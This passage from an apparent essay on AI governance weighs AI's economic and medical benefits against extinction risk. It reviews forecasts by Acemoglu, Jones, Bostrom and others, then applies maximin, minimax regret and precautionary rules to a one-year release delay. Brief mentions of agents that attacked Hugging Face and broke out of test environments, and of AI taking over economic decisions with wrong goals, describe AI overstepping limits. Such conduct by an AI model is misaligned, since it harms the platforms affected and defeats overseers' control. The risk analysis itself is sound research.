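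Other economists already see AI's influence. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson pointed to revised figures showing that the United States added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, not the 584,000 first estimated, which would mean that fewer workers produced the country's output than first thought. According to notes from Princeton (2026), 6,000 executives told Nick Bloom and colleagues that AI had made little difference to productivity in the past three years but would double productivity growth in the next three. The executives may be expecting too much, since Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that measured gains at US firms are smaller than the gains executives perceive.

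Weak official figures do not prove that the gains are missing. Before a new general technology raises output, companies have to retrain staff and reorganise their work. National accounts record the wages of the people who do this but do not count the improved organisation as output, so measured productivity is too low at first and grows too fast later. Syverson calls this the productivity J-curve and says that the first phase can last well over ten years. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes optimistic forecasts hard to test, because ten years of disappointing figures would be consistent with them. GDP also leaves out most of what people get from AI at home, such as help understanding a hospital letter, and it does not include the value of living longer.

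### The largest gains anyone expects

In his essay, Amodei assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies. He guesses that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. Deaths from cancer might fall by 95 per cent or more, and people might live twice as long.

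The case for this rests on how biology advances. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, typically a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress. A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that a shortage of talent limits progress. Many of these discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

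AI's recent successes in mathematics make the assumption about its intelligence much easier to accept. They are weaker evidence about biology, because a proof doesn't require cell cultures or patients. Amodei admits that the list of cures follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. If the forecast is roughly right, a one-year delay would mean a year's worth of preventable deaths, possibly millions. A developer needs to know how many of those deaths depend on its next model, but nobody has estimated this.

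### How far economists disagree

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates AI's effect on the economy with a short formula:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu's paper concluded that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in ten years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that by June 2026 Acemoglu's figure was about 0.55 per cent, with companies profitably automating about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term. These numbers imply an average saving of 11 per cent per task, since the productivity gain is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving on each. If AI affected 20 per cent of tasks and saved 30 per cent on each, the same formula would give a gain of 6 per cent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts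 of AI on Productivity* points out that the economists Aghion and Bunel used the formula with other inputs and reached a very different conclusion.

Acemoglu's low estimate depends partly on the views that current models are bad at difficult work and that huge gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence. Less than three months after that interview, AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, which weakens the first view, at least for work people do at a computer.

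Other sceptics accept that AI is advancing very fast. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but that economic growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4 to 5 per cent, which would still be massive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) notes that US growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year through electricity, engines and the internet, because growth is limited by the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Perhaps growth would have slowed without those inventions, in which case AI could be very valuable without raising the growth rate.

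*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), gives three scenarios, without probabilities, in which US GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast in each of five groups, including employees of AI companies, was growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Amodei has projected 10 to 20 per cent a year. After a decade, an economy growing at 10 per cent a year is 2.6 times as large, while Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI would make it about one per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

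The forecasts are so far apart that the economic benefits of AI are also subject to Knightian uncertainty. Detailed forecasts of benefits are therefore less reliable than they seem next to vague warnings of harm. Assessors also have to weigh benefits against risks from the same scenario. The 32 per cent gain requires AI to do almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and a world that depends on AI to that extent has far more ways to go wrong than the one with a gain of 1.6 per cent. The model that produced these figures leaves out catastrophic risks.

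### Benefits nobody has thought of

Defenders of faster development can argue that the best uses of a technology are often ones nobody predicted, so anyone who allows for unknown harms should allow for unknown benefits too. For example, Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that in 1998 the economist Paul Krugman expected the internet to matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Researchers have since estimated large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. Similarly, nobody studying the immune systems of bacteria in the 1980s could have foreseen that such work would lead to gene editing.

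The argument works against giving up a technology permanently because of unknown harms, since that would also mean giving up its unknown benefits permanently. It has less force against a delay. If the stronger model's unlisted benefits are worth as much as its listed ones, waiting a year costs about 385 billion dollars instead of 192 billion, but the loss is still only one year's benefits. A delay also gives users a year less to discover new uses, although a staged release would let some of them start during the delay.

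Large unknown benefits are also a reason to fear the worst harms more. A catastrophe that ended civilisation, or damaged it permanently, would destroy every future benefit, including those nobody has imagined. Someone who expects AI to bring large unforeseen benefits should therefore consider delay worse, and such a catastrophe much worse, than they otherwise would.

### Harms nobody can undo

People who favour delay argue that unknown benefits differ from unknown harms because society can usually stop a benefit and restart it, while some harms are permanent. For example, once chemists understood that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, manufacturers could switch to other gases and people kept their refrigerators, but the CFCs already in the air stayed there for decades. Similarly, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.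 If the developer waits a year and the model turns out to be safe, people lose about a year's benefits, but if it releases the model and the harm is permanent, the loss isn't limited in that way.

The argument is weaker where the harm can be repaired, as most harms from AI so far can be. Hugging Face shut out the attacking agents within days, and Waymo took its cars off the freeways. The argument also fails to separate AI's risks from its benefits when delaying the benefits causes deaths, because the death of a patient waiting for a drug is as permanent as a death caused by a faulty model. The two still differ in scale, since deaths from a delay stop accumulating when the delay ends, while the worst permanent harms could affect everyone, including people not yet born.

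A release that the developer could easily reverse in its first month may be very hard to reverse after five years, because withdrawing a model does damage once hospitals and businesses have rebuilt their work around it. For the developer in the example, irreversibility is a strong reason not to publish the model for anyone to download, but a weak reason to deny medical researchers monitored access. The developer can withdraw that access, and it supports the benefits that a delay would reduce most.

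## Weighing benefits against a risk given as a probability

If decision makers agree on the probability that launching a very powerful AI would kill everyone, they can ask how high that probability may be before the expected benefits stop justifying the launch. Published answers range from less than one in 700,000 to anything short of certain extinction. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how much extra wealth is worth to people who already live well, how much life itself is worth, and whether AI would lengthen people's lives.

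### Trading survival for growth

The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides on everyone's behalf how long to run an AI. While it runs, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, but each year also brings a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. Jones calls the risk figure "completely made up" and uses it only to illustrate the trade-off. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. The planner chooses T to maximise

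e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u is the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of life at a given level of consumption, and being dead counts as zero. For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and consumption then stays the same forever.

One more year of AI costs a share δ of everyone's utility, δ × u(c). It also adds growth worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which is when

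u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 for an average American today, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10. Because 6 is less than 10, the planner starts the AI, and stops it once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

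How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(c/c₀), which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, so the planner accepts a chance of human extinction of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

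Economists often assume greater curvature than that of logarithmic utility, which is 1. A curvature of 2 gives u = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A year of life now yields 6 units of utility, and unlimited wealth would raise that only to 7. The planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. With a curvature of 3, the planner stops after less than two and a half years, at a risk of about 2 per cent.

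The 33 per cent result also depends heavily on the made-up risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below the value of a year of life today. The planner then never starts the AI, even with logarithmic utility.

### What longer lives are worth

In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-off risk at launch and adds deaths from ordinary causes. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that the benefits of AI would justify.

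| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If utility is exactly logarithmic, it has no upper limit, so unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. With a curvature of 2, utility cannot rise above 7. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to that level anyway, so unlimited wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does.

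Halving mortality makes a much bigger difference because, as Jones puts it, mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". The planner discounts the future by 1 per cent a year and loses another 1 per cent of people to death, so a steady stream of well-being is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of it. If mortality falls to 0.5 per cent, the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The planner breaks even when

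(1 − x) × 67 = 50

which gives x = 25 per cent before counting any growth at all. Most of the tolerance for risk in the last column therefore comes from longer lives, except when utility is nearly logarithmic.

Caring more about the distant future strengthens this effect. With very little discounting, an AI that brings unlimited wealth and halves mortality justifies a risk of more than 90 per cent. An AI that brings only the wealth justifies a risk of 3 per cent at a curvature of 2 and 1 per cent at a curvature of 3. The first figure is so high partly because the model holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. Jones gives a simpler example without that feature, in which doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive and justifies a risk of 50 per cent. Readers who doubt that a world with twice as many people is twice as good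 have reason to reject these figures.

Jones assumes that AI would reduce mortality and does not try to show it. If the planner sees only a one in ten chance that AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 drops from 29 per cent to about 8 per cent.

### Why another model is far stricter

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question and get much lower limits. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently deprives it of power. They assume that growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year requires AI to take over the main decisions in the economy, because people would be too slow, and that everyone dies if the AI's goals turn out to be wrong. With growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, a planner with logarithmic utility accepts a risk of up to 45 per cent. At a curvature of 1.5 the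 limit is 0.28 per cent, and at a curvature of 2 it is about one in 87,000. Slower growth and very little discounting lower that to about one in 735,000.

Jones's limit at a curvature of 2 was about 5 per cent, so curvature alone can't explain the gap. Most of it comes from the value assigned to being alive. Jones sets that value to match what Americans will pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the lowest consumption a person can survive on, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million to someone who consumes $40,000 a year. At a curvature of 2, it is worth nearly $1.9 billion. Nobody makes everyday choices about safety as if a year of life were worth that much, so the strictest limits deserve little weight.

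Their main conclusion is that even a small chance of extinction justifies spending a lot on safety. This conclusion does not depend on those limits, and Jones reaches a similar one with ordinary values.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The planner in Jones's earlier models can choose whether to use the AI or how long to run it, but can't reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, supposes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI in the next decade is at least that large. Jones doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount, and the pandemic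 was short, but the comparison shows that a rich country will accept a large economic loss to avoid a risk of this size.

A more careful estimate uses the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments pay for small reductions in risk divided by the number of deaths those reductions are expected to prevent. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use a figure of about that size when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 per cent of GDP a year.

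The best level of spending also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In the main example, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best plan is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Because these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges, with the risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

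In a third of the simulations, however, the best plan was to spend nothing. That happens when, approximately,

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and W is what it would be worth paying to eliminate all the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. In the main example the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.6 if spending is five times less effective, and to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1. The case for heavy spending therefore needs evidence that safety work reduces the danger as well as evidence that the danger is real, and Jones has only an assumed range for ξ.

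### Comparing life expectancies

The strongest version of the case for speed comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Some critics compare building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive is going to die and about 170,000 people do so every day. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, people would live for about 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years. Launching it raises average life expectancy if

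(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 per cent. The general form is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If AI adds only 20 years to the average life and does not improve its quality, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it adds no years but makes each one twice as good, the limit is 50 per cent.

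This version allows only a launch now or never. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time, from p₀ today to p₀e^(−rt) after t years. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth every year. The best delay is 8.8 years, by which time the risk is 32 per cent. Waiting another year at that point would cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during the year, and they would have had a 68 per cent chance of surviving the launch and living to 1,400, so the wait would also lose about 1.7 points. The table gives the best delay for other cases, calculated from the same formula.

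| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting gains little, and so does very fast progress, because the work is soon done. Discounting the future favours waiting, since most of the 1,400 years are a long way off. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the best delay in the example rises from 8.8 to 15.3 years. Bostrom also tries versions in which safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, and these often favour a short pause just before release.

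The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life, but most real deaths come in old age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the 8.3 billion people alive. Using that rate in the formula raises the best delay in the example from 9 years to 29. But 29 years is too long, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, so the best delay is somewhere between the two.

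### Objections to the 97 per cent limit

Readers on an online forum where Bostrom posted the paper called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Some expected much longer lives, and others doubted that everyone would get the treatment. Longer lives would hardly change the result, since 14,000 years would only raise the limit on the acceptable risk of immediate death from 97 to 99.7 per cent. Doubt about the treatment matters more. If a successful launch had a one in ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, the limit would still be 77 per cent. With a one in a hundred chance, it would be 25 per cent.

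Many people would refuse that trade, and Bostrom accepts that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. A later version of the model therefore gives less weight to each additional year, which makes the best delays longer. Its weights come from studies in health economics, and it is doubtful that they hold for a life of 1,400 years.

Some readers also objected that superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. If ordinary medicine or a narrower AI system slowed ageing within a few decades, people could wait while the risk fell. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay but doesn't estimate how likely it is. That likelihood matters a great deal, because the gain from launching now is 1,400 years minus however long people would live otherwise.

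The most serious objection is that the model counts only people who are already alive. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work stressed how much is at stake for future generations. A forum reader pointed out that the model treats two launches as equally good: one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, and one that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people but lets the rest live for 1,400 years. The second would horrify most people, yet it at least leaves survivors who can have descendants. Jones acknowledges the same feature in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and adds that many people would intuitively want lower limits on extinction risk.

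Counting future people changes the result dramatically. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive at its present size for another 10,000 years, and that a successful launch would not affect this. That adds about 10,000 years of life per living person to both sides of the inequality:

(1 − x) × (1,400 + 10,000) > 40 + 10,000

The limit falls from 97 per cent to 12 per cent, or to 0.14 per cent if humanity would otherwise last a million years. These limits would rise again if the AI protected humanity from other dangers, which Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence could do. People who care mainly about the living can also reply that most public spending already favours the living over distant generations. But someone who gives future people even modest weight cannot use the 97 per cent figure.

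Haggstrom adds that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in return for a thousand years of life, and that Bostrom never mentions their consent. No survey supports the first claim, but it is plausible.

Bostrom answers that the limit is not a recommendation. The inequality shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, and he states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls the choice to leave future people for later work "a kind of deniability clause" and fears that policymakers will take the results literally. Bostrom is right about what the inequality proves, but the paper also offers a practical summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards very capable AI and being ready to slow down before full deployment. Readers therefore have some reason to treat the paper as advice.

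### Two sums for a one-year delay

The developer considering a twelve-month wait has a simpler problem than these planners because it does not need to know the total risk of disaster. It can calculate the break-even risk, which is the change in the probability of a harm at which a decision's gains equal its losses, and ask whether waiting would change the probability by more than that.

Suppose first that the delay costs 200 billion dollars and no lives. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, and each life is worth $10 million, the loss would be 3,400 trillion dollars. The break-even risk is

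200 billion / 3,400 trillion ≈ 0.00006

or about 0.006 percentage points. The delay pays if it cuts the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about one in 17,000. That amounts to asking each American to pay $590 to remove a one in 17,000 chance of dying, which is the kind of small trade that the $10 million figure comes from. If people can keep using the current model and the delay costs only 48 billion dollars, the break-even risk drops to 0.0014 points. If late adoption slows growth for years and the cost is 769 billion, it rises to 0.023 points.

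Now suppose that the AI would have prevented every death in the world from the day of its release. A year's delay would then cost about 62 million lives. Both sides of the comparison are lives, so there is no need to put a price on them:

62 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0075

The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.75 percentage points, nearly 130 times the reduction needed when only money is counted.

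If the developer believes that a year of extra testing would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and it counts the delay as costing 200 billion dollars, the delay is worth about 17 times its cost. If it instead counts every death in the world during that year as a loss from the delay, the delay loses more than seven times as many lives as it saves. The developer's view of the danger is the same in both cases, so the results differ only because it has counted different benefits.

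No single release could prevent every death in its first year. If a release would prevent 1 per cent of deaths, or 620,000, the break-even risk is 0.0075 points, close to the figure for money alone. If it would prevent 10,000 deaths, those lives account for only about 0.0001 points of the break-even risk. The limit also depends on the age of the people saved. If they would gain ten years each, while the average victim of a catastrophe would lose 40, counting years instead of lives lowers the limit from 0.75 points to about 0.19.

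An executive who wants to use the higher limit therefore has to show how many deaths releasing this model this year would prevent, and a critic who wants to use the lower one has to explain why it would prevent none. The right limit probably depends more on that evidence than on the curvature of utility, because one year's economic gains are small compared with the value of everyone's life.

### A risk figure for dangers nobody has described

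None of these models estimates the probability of disaster. Growiec and Prettner show how one might build it up from four smaller probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which were right at first go wrong later and cannot be corrected (p₄). The total is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

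If each of the four probabilities is 50 per cent, the total is 19 per cent. If each is 10 per cent, the total is 0.19 per cent, a hundred times less. The expert estimates collected range from below 0.01 per cent to above 95 per cent, which is about as wide as the range of acceptable risks.

Even perfect estimates of the four probabilities would understate the total risk because, as Growiec and Prettner point out, the formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people. The x in the inequalities is the chance that everyone dies from any cause connected with the launch, so it also has to include causes that nobody has described.

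Unforeseen dangers raise the total risk, but they strengthen the case for a delay only if the developer would learn something during it that makes the launch safer. Suppose a year of further work would remove one tenth of the risk from unforeseen dangers. A delay costing 200 billion dollars is then worthwhile if that risk is above 0.06 per cent. If launching without the delay would have prevented every death in the world that year, the risk must be above 7.5 per cent to justify waiting. Tests that find no problems can't show that the risk is below 0.06 per cent, and a list of past surprises doesn't show that it is above 7.5 per cent. A year of private testing might remove none of the risk if the danger would come to light only after the model was in wide use.

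The same problem affects the formula for safety spending. Suppose the unlisted dangers are as large as the risk in Jones's main example, but spending is only a tenth as effective against them because nobody knows what to spend the money on. The product for these dangers is then 0.3 instead of 3, so the best plan under the formula is to spend nothing on them. Precautions that work against unidentified dangers, such as isolating test systems or keeping a release small enough to reverse, may avoid this result.

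Most of these models also reduce uncertainty about the risk to a single average. If the only choice is to launch or never launch, a planner who is sure that the risk is 5 per cent makes the same decision as one who thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 10 per cent. But the second planner has much more to gain from learning the actual risk before launching. One of Bostrom's later versions includes this kind of learning. The planner knows only that the risk starts at one of seven levels between 1 and 99 per cent. Riskier systems fail more safety tests, so the planner launches early if the tests go well and waits if they do not. With unforeseeable harms, the planner may not know what range to start from, and the tests may not detect the danger at all.

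## Choosing when no probability can be given

Every calculation in the last section needed a probability of disaster, or at least a range of probabilities. A developer may have neither for harms that nobody has described. Decision theorists have devised rules that use no probabilities and compare only how good or bad each option's outcomes could be. These rules give expected benefits very different weight, which is easiest to see by applying them all to the same decision.

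### One decision under several rules

The developer can release its stronger model now, release it in stages or wait a year. Suppose the model either has a hidden danger or does not. The table gives an invented net benefit for each outcome.

| | No hidden danger | Hidden danger |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000 |
| Staged release | 80 | −200 |
| Wait | 60 | −20 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −1,000, −200 and −20, so the developer waits. Gains don't affect the choice, which would be the same if an immediate release offered a million units instead of 100.

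Minimax regret does take the gains into account. The regret of an outcome is the gap between it and the best result the developer could have had in the same circumstances. The regrets are 0, 20 and 40 if there is no hidden danger, and 980, 180 and 0 if there is one. Waiting has the smallest maximum regret, 40, so it is also the best choice under this rule.

Maximin and minimax regret do not always lead to the same choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of a dying lake that iron acetate may or may not save. Treating the lake does some harm to land animals, so the worst case is a dead lake and harmed animals. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing, while minimax regret favours treatment, because people would regret losing a lake they could have saved. Philosophers disagree about which choice is the cautious one.

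Another defect of minimax regret is that adding an option the developer will not take can change its choice between two others. Suppose someone proposes publishing the model for anyone to download, which is worth 300 without a hidden danger and −5,000 with one. This option has by far the largest maximum regret, so a developer following the rule rejects it. But the best possible result without a danger is now 300, which raises the regrets of the original options in that column to 200, 220 and 240. The developer therefore switches from waiting to staged release, which now has the smallest maximum regret, 220 against 240 for waiting.

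Expected value weights each outcome by its probability. If the chance of a hidden danger is p, the three options are worth

release now: 100 − 1,100p
staged release: 80 − 280p
wait: 60 − 80p

Releasing now is best if p is below 2.4 per cent, staged release is best between 2.4 and 10 per cent, and waiting is best above that. The developer may not need an exact figure for p. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases in which people know only that a probability lies between two limits. If the developer is confident that p is between 3 and 8 per cent, staged release is best across the whole range. If it can say only that p is between 1 and 20 per cent, each of the three options is best for some values in the range.

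When no probabilities are available, one old approach is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. If "hidden danger" and "no hidden danger" each get 50 per cent, waiting is clearly best. But if the developer divided "no hidden danger" into 50 different ways for things to go well, the danger would be one possibility in 51, and releasing now would be best. Sunstein calls this approach essentially arbitrary.

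The Hurwicz criterion replaces the probability with a degree of pessimism, which is the weight the developer gives to each option's worst outcome. The best outcome gets the remaining weight. With only two columns, the arithmetic is the same as before, so a developer with a pessimism of 5 per cent would choose staged release. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) counts this rule as a form of precaution in certain settings. Someone still has to set the degree of pessimism, and testing the model cannot help with this because the number describes the developer's attitude to risk.

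Some economists argue that people always act on probabilities. Milton Friedman held that people's choices reveal what those probabilities are. On this view, a developer that releases now must put the danger below 2.4 per cent. Sunstein replies that we can also infer probabilities from the behaviour of two Labradors, even though the dogs can still face real uncertainty. Nor does a probability inferred from the developer's decision give the developer a reason for making it.

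Now suppose that a disaster not caused by AI, such as a pandemic, might strike during the year, and that only the stronger AI would avert it.

| | No hidden danger | Hidden danger | Outside disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000 | 50 |
| Staged release | 80 | −200 | 0 |
| Wait | 60 | −20 | −1,500 |

With the added column, waiting has the worst outcome in the table. Maximin favours staged release, whose worst outcome is −200, and so does minimax regret. The choice has changed even though the developer has learned nothing new about its model or the chance of a pandemic, and adding another column could change it again.

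Under expected value, a new column is weighted by its probability. If the outside disaster has a 1 per cent chance, waiting is best only when the chance of a hidden danger is above 17.4 per cent. If the outside disaster has a one in a million chance, the old limit of 10 per cent barely changes. Maximin treats both cases alike, so anyone who uses it needs a separate rule for which possibilities belong in the table.

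### Which possibilities belong in the table

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) examines arguments from mere possibility, in which someone opposes an action because it could lead to a terrible result. Some are sound. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, "it can be loaded" is a good enough reason to stop. But people can invent such arguments without limit, because almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war.

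Hansson proposes two tests. One is to ask whether the same choice could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. Insect-sized flying robots could carry out attacks, but they could also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. The other test is to ask whether the effect is just as plausible without the choice. Critics said nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor, but so could any other useful technology funded instead. This test applies to benefits too. Nanotechnology might lead to cheap ways to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology.

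The case for including the outside disaster in the table looks weaker after these tests. A pandemic is possible, but to justify the column the developer has to explain why this model would avert it, why nothing else would, and why a model released a year later would be too late. The tests also remove some dangers from the case against release. Agents can break out of a test environment whether or not the developer releases the model, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so that danger does not by itself count in favour of waiting.

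Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, makes these tests part of a five-step procedure. The procedure includes judging how serious a possibility is by its novelty, whether it is limited in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems. A general-purpose model with millions of users raises concern on all three counts, but these criteria are broad enough to fit its possible benefits too.

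According to Hopster, scholars who work on precaution seem to agree that it is warranted only against realistic threats. This requirement excludes far-fetched fears, but it still depends on probabilities because, as Sunstein observes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has given it at least a rough probability. It also excludes every unforeseeable harm if it is applied to one harm at a time, since nobody can show that a harm is realistic before someone has described it. The conditions in OpenAI's and Meta's safety frameworks have much the same effect. It makes more sense to ask whether serious surprises of some kind are realistic, given how the system works and how many people will use it.

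### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules based on the idea that lack of proof should not delay protection. The best-known weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens harm, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

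Under the weak version, a developer could not ignore a credible warning about its model just because the evidence was incomplete, but it could still weigh costs and benefits. Under the strong version, it would have to show that the model was safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this need not mean absolute proof, only evidence up to some agreed standard. Placing the burden of proof on developers gives them a reason to look for dangers, whereas a rule of "safe until proven otherwise" can reward them for not looking. The choice of standard matters for unforeseeable harms because no number of clean tests could meet a very strict one.

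In 2005 Sunstein objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulation and inaction carry risks too. In both tables, every option could end in a loss, so a rule against any possible loss would forbid releasing, staging and waiting. Sunstein argued that weaker versions are trivial, since hardly anyone demands absolute proof before acting.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacked a version few people hold, because most versions apply only to severe dangers. Suppose the principle forbids options that could lose more than 500 units. In the first table, it rules out releasing now. In the second, it rules out both releasing now and waiting, which leaves staged release. The philosopher Martin Peterson has described a similar rule, in which people first reject the options that could end too badly and then choose among the rest by some other method. Benefits count in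 that choice, but they cannot restore an option that has been rejected.

The outcome now depends on the limit. At 2,000 the rule forbids nothing, and at 100 it forbids every option in the second table. The philosopher Daniel Steel's version of the principle addresses the problem of forbidding every option by requiring that the principle not forbid the precaution it recommends. A developer could still choose the limit that produces the answer it wants, so it should set the limit before filling in the table.

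### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) defends maximin for a limited set of cases. In an example that Sunstein quotes, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should choose B. Gardiner's conditions, which build on work by John Rawls, explain why:

- there are no reliable probabilities;
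- the person cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the other options have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

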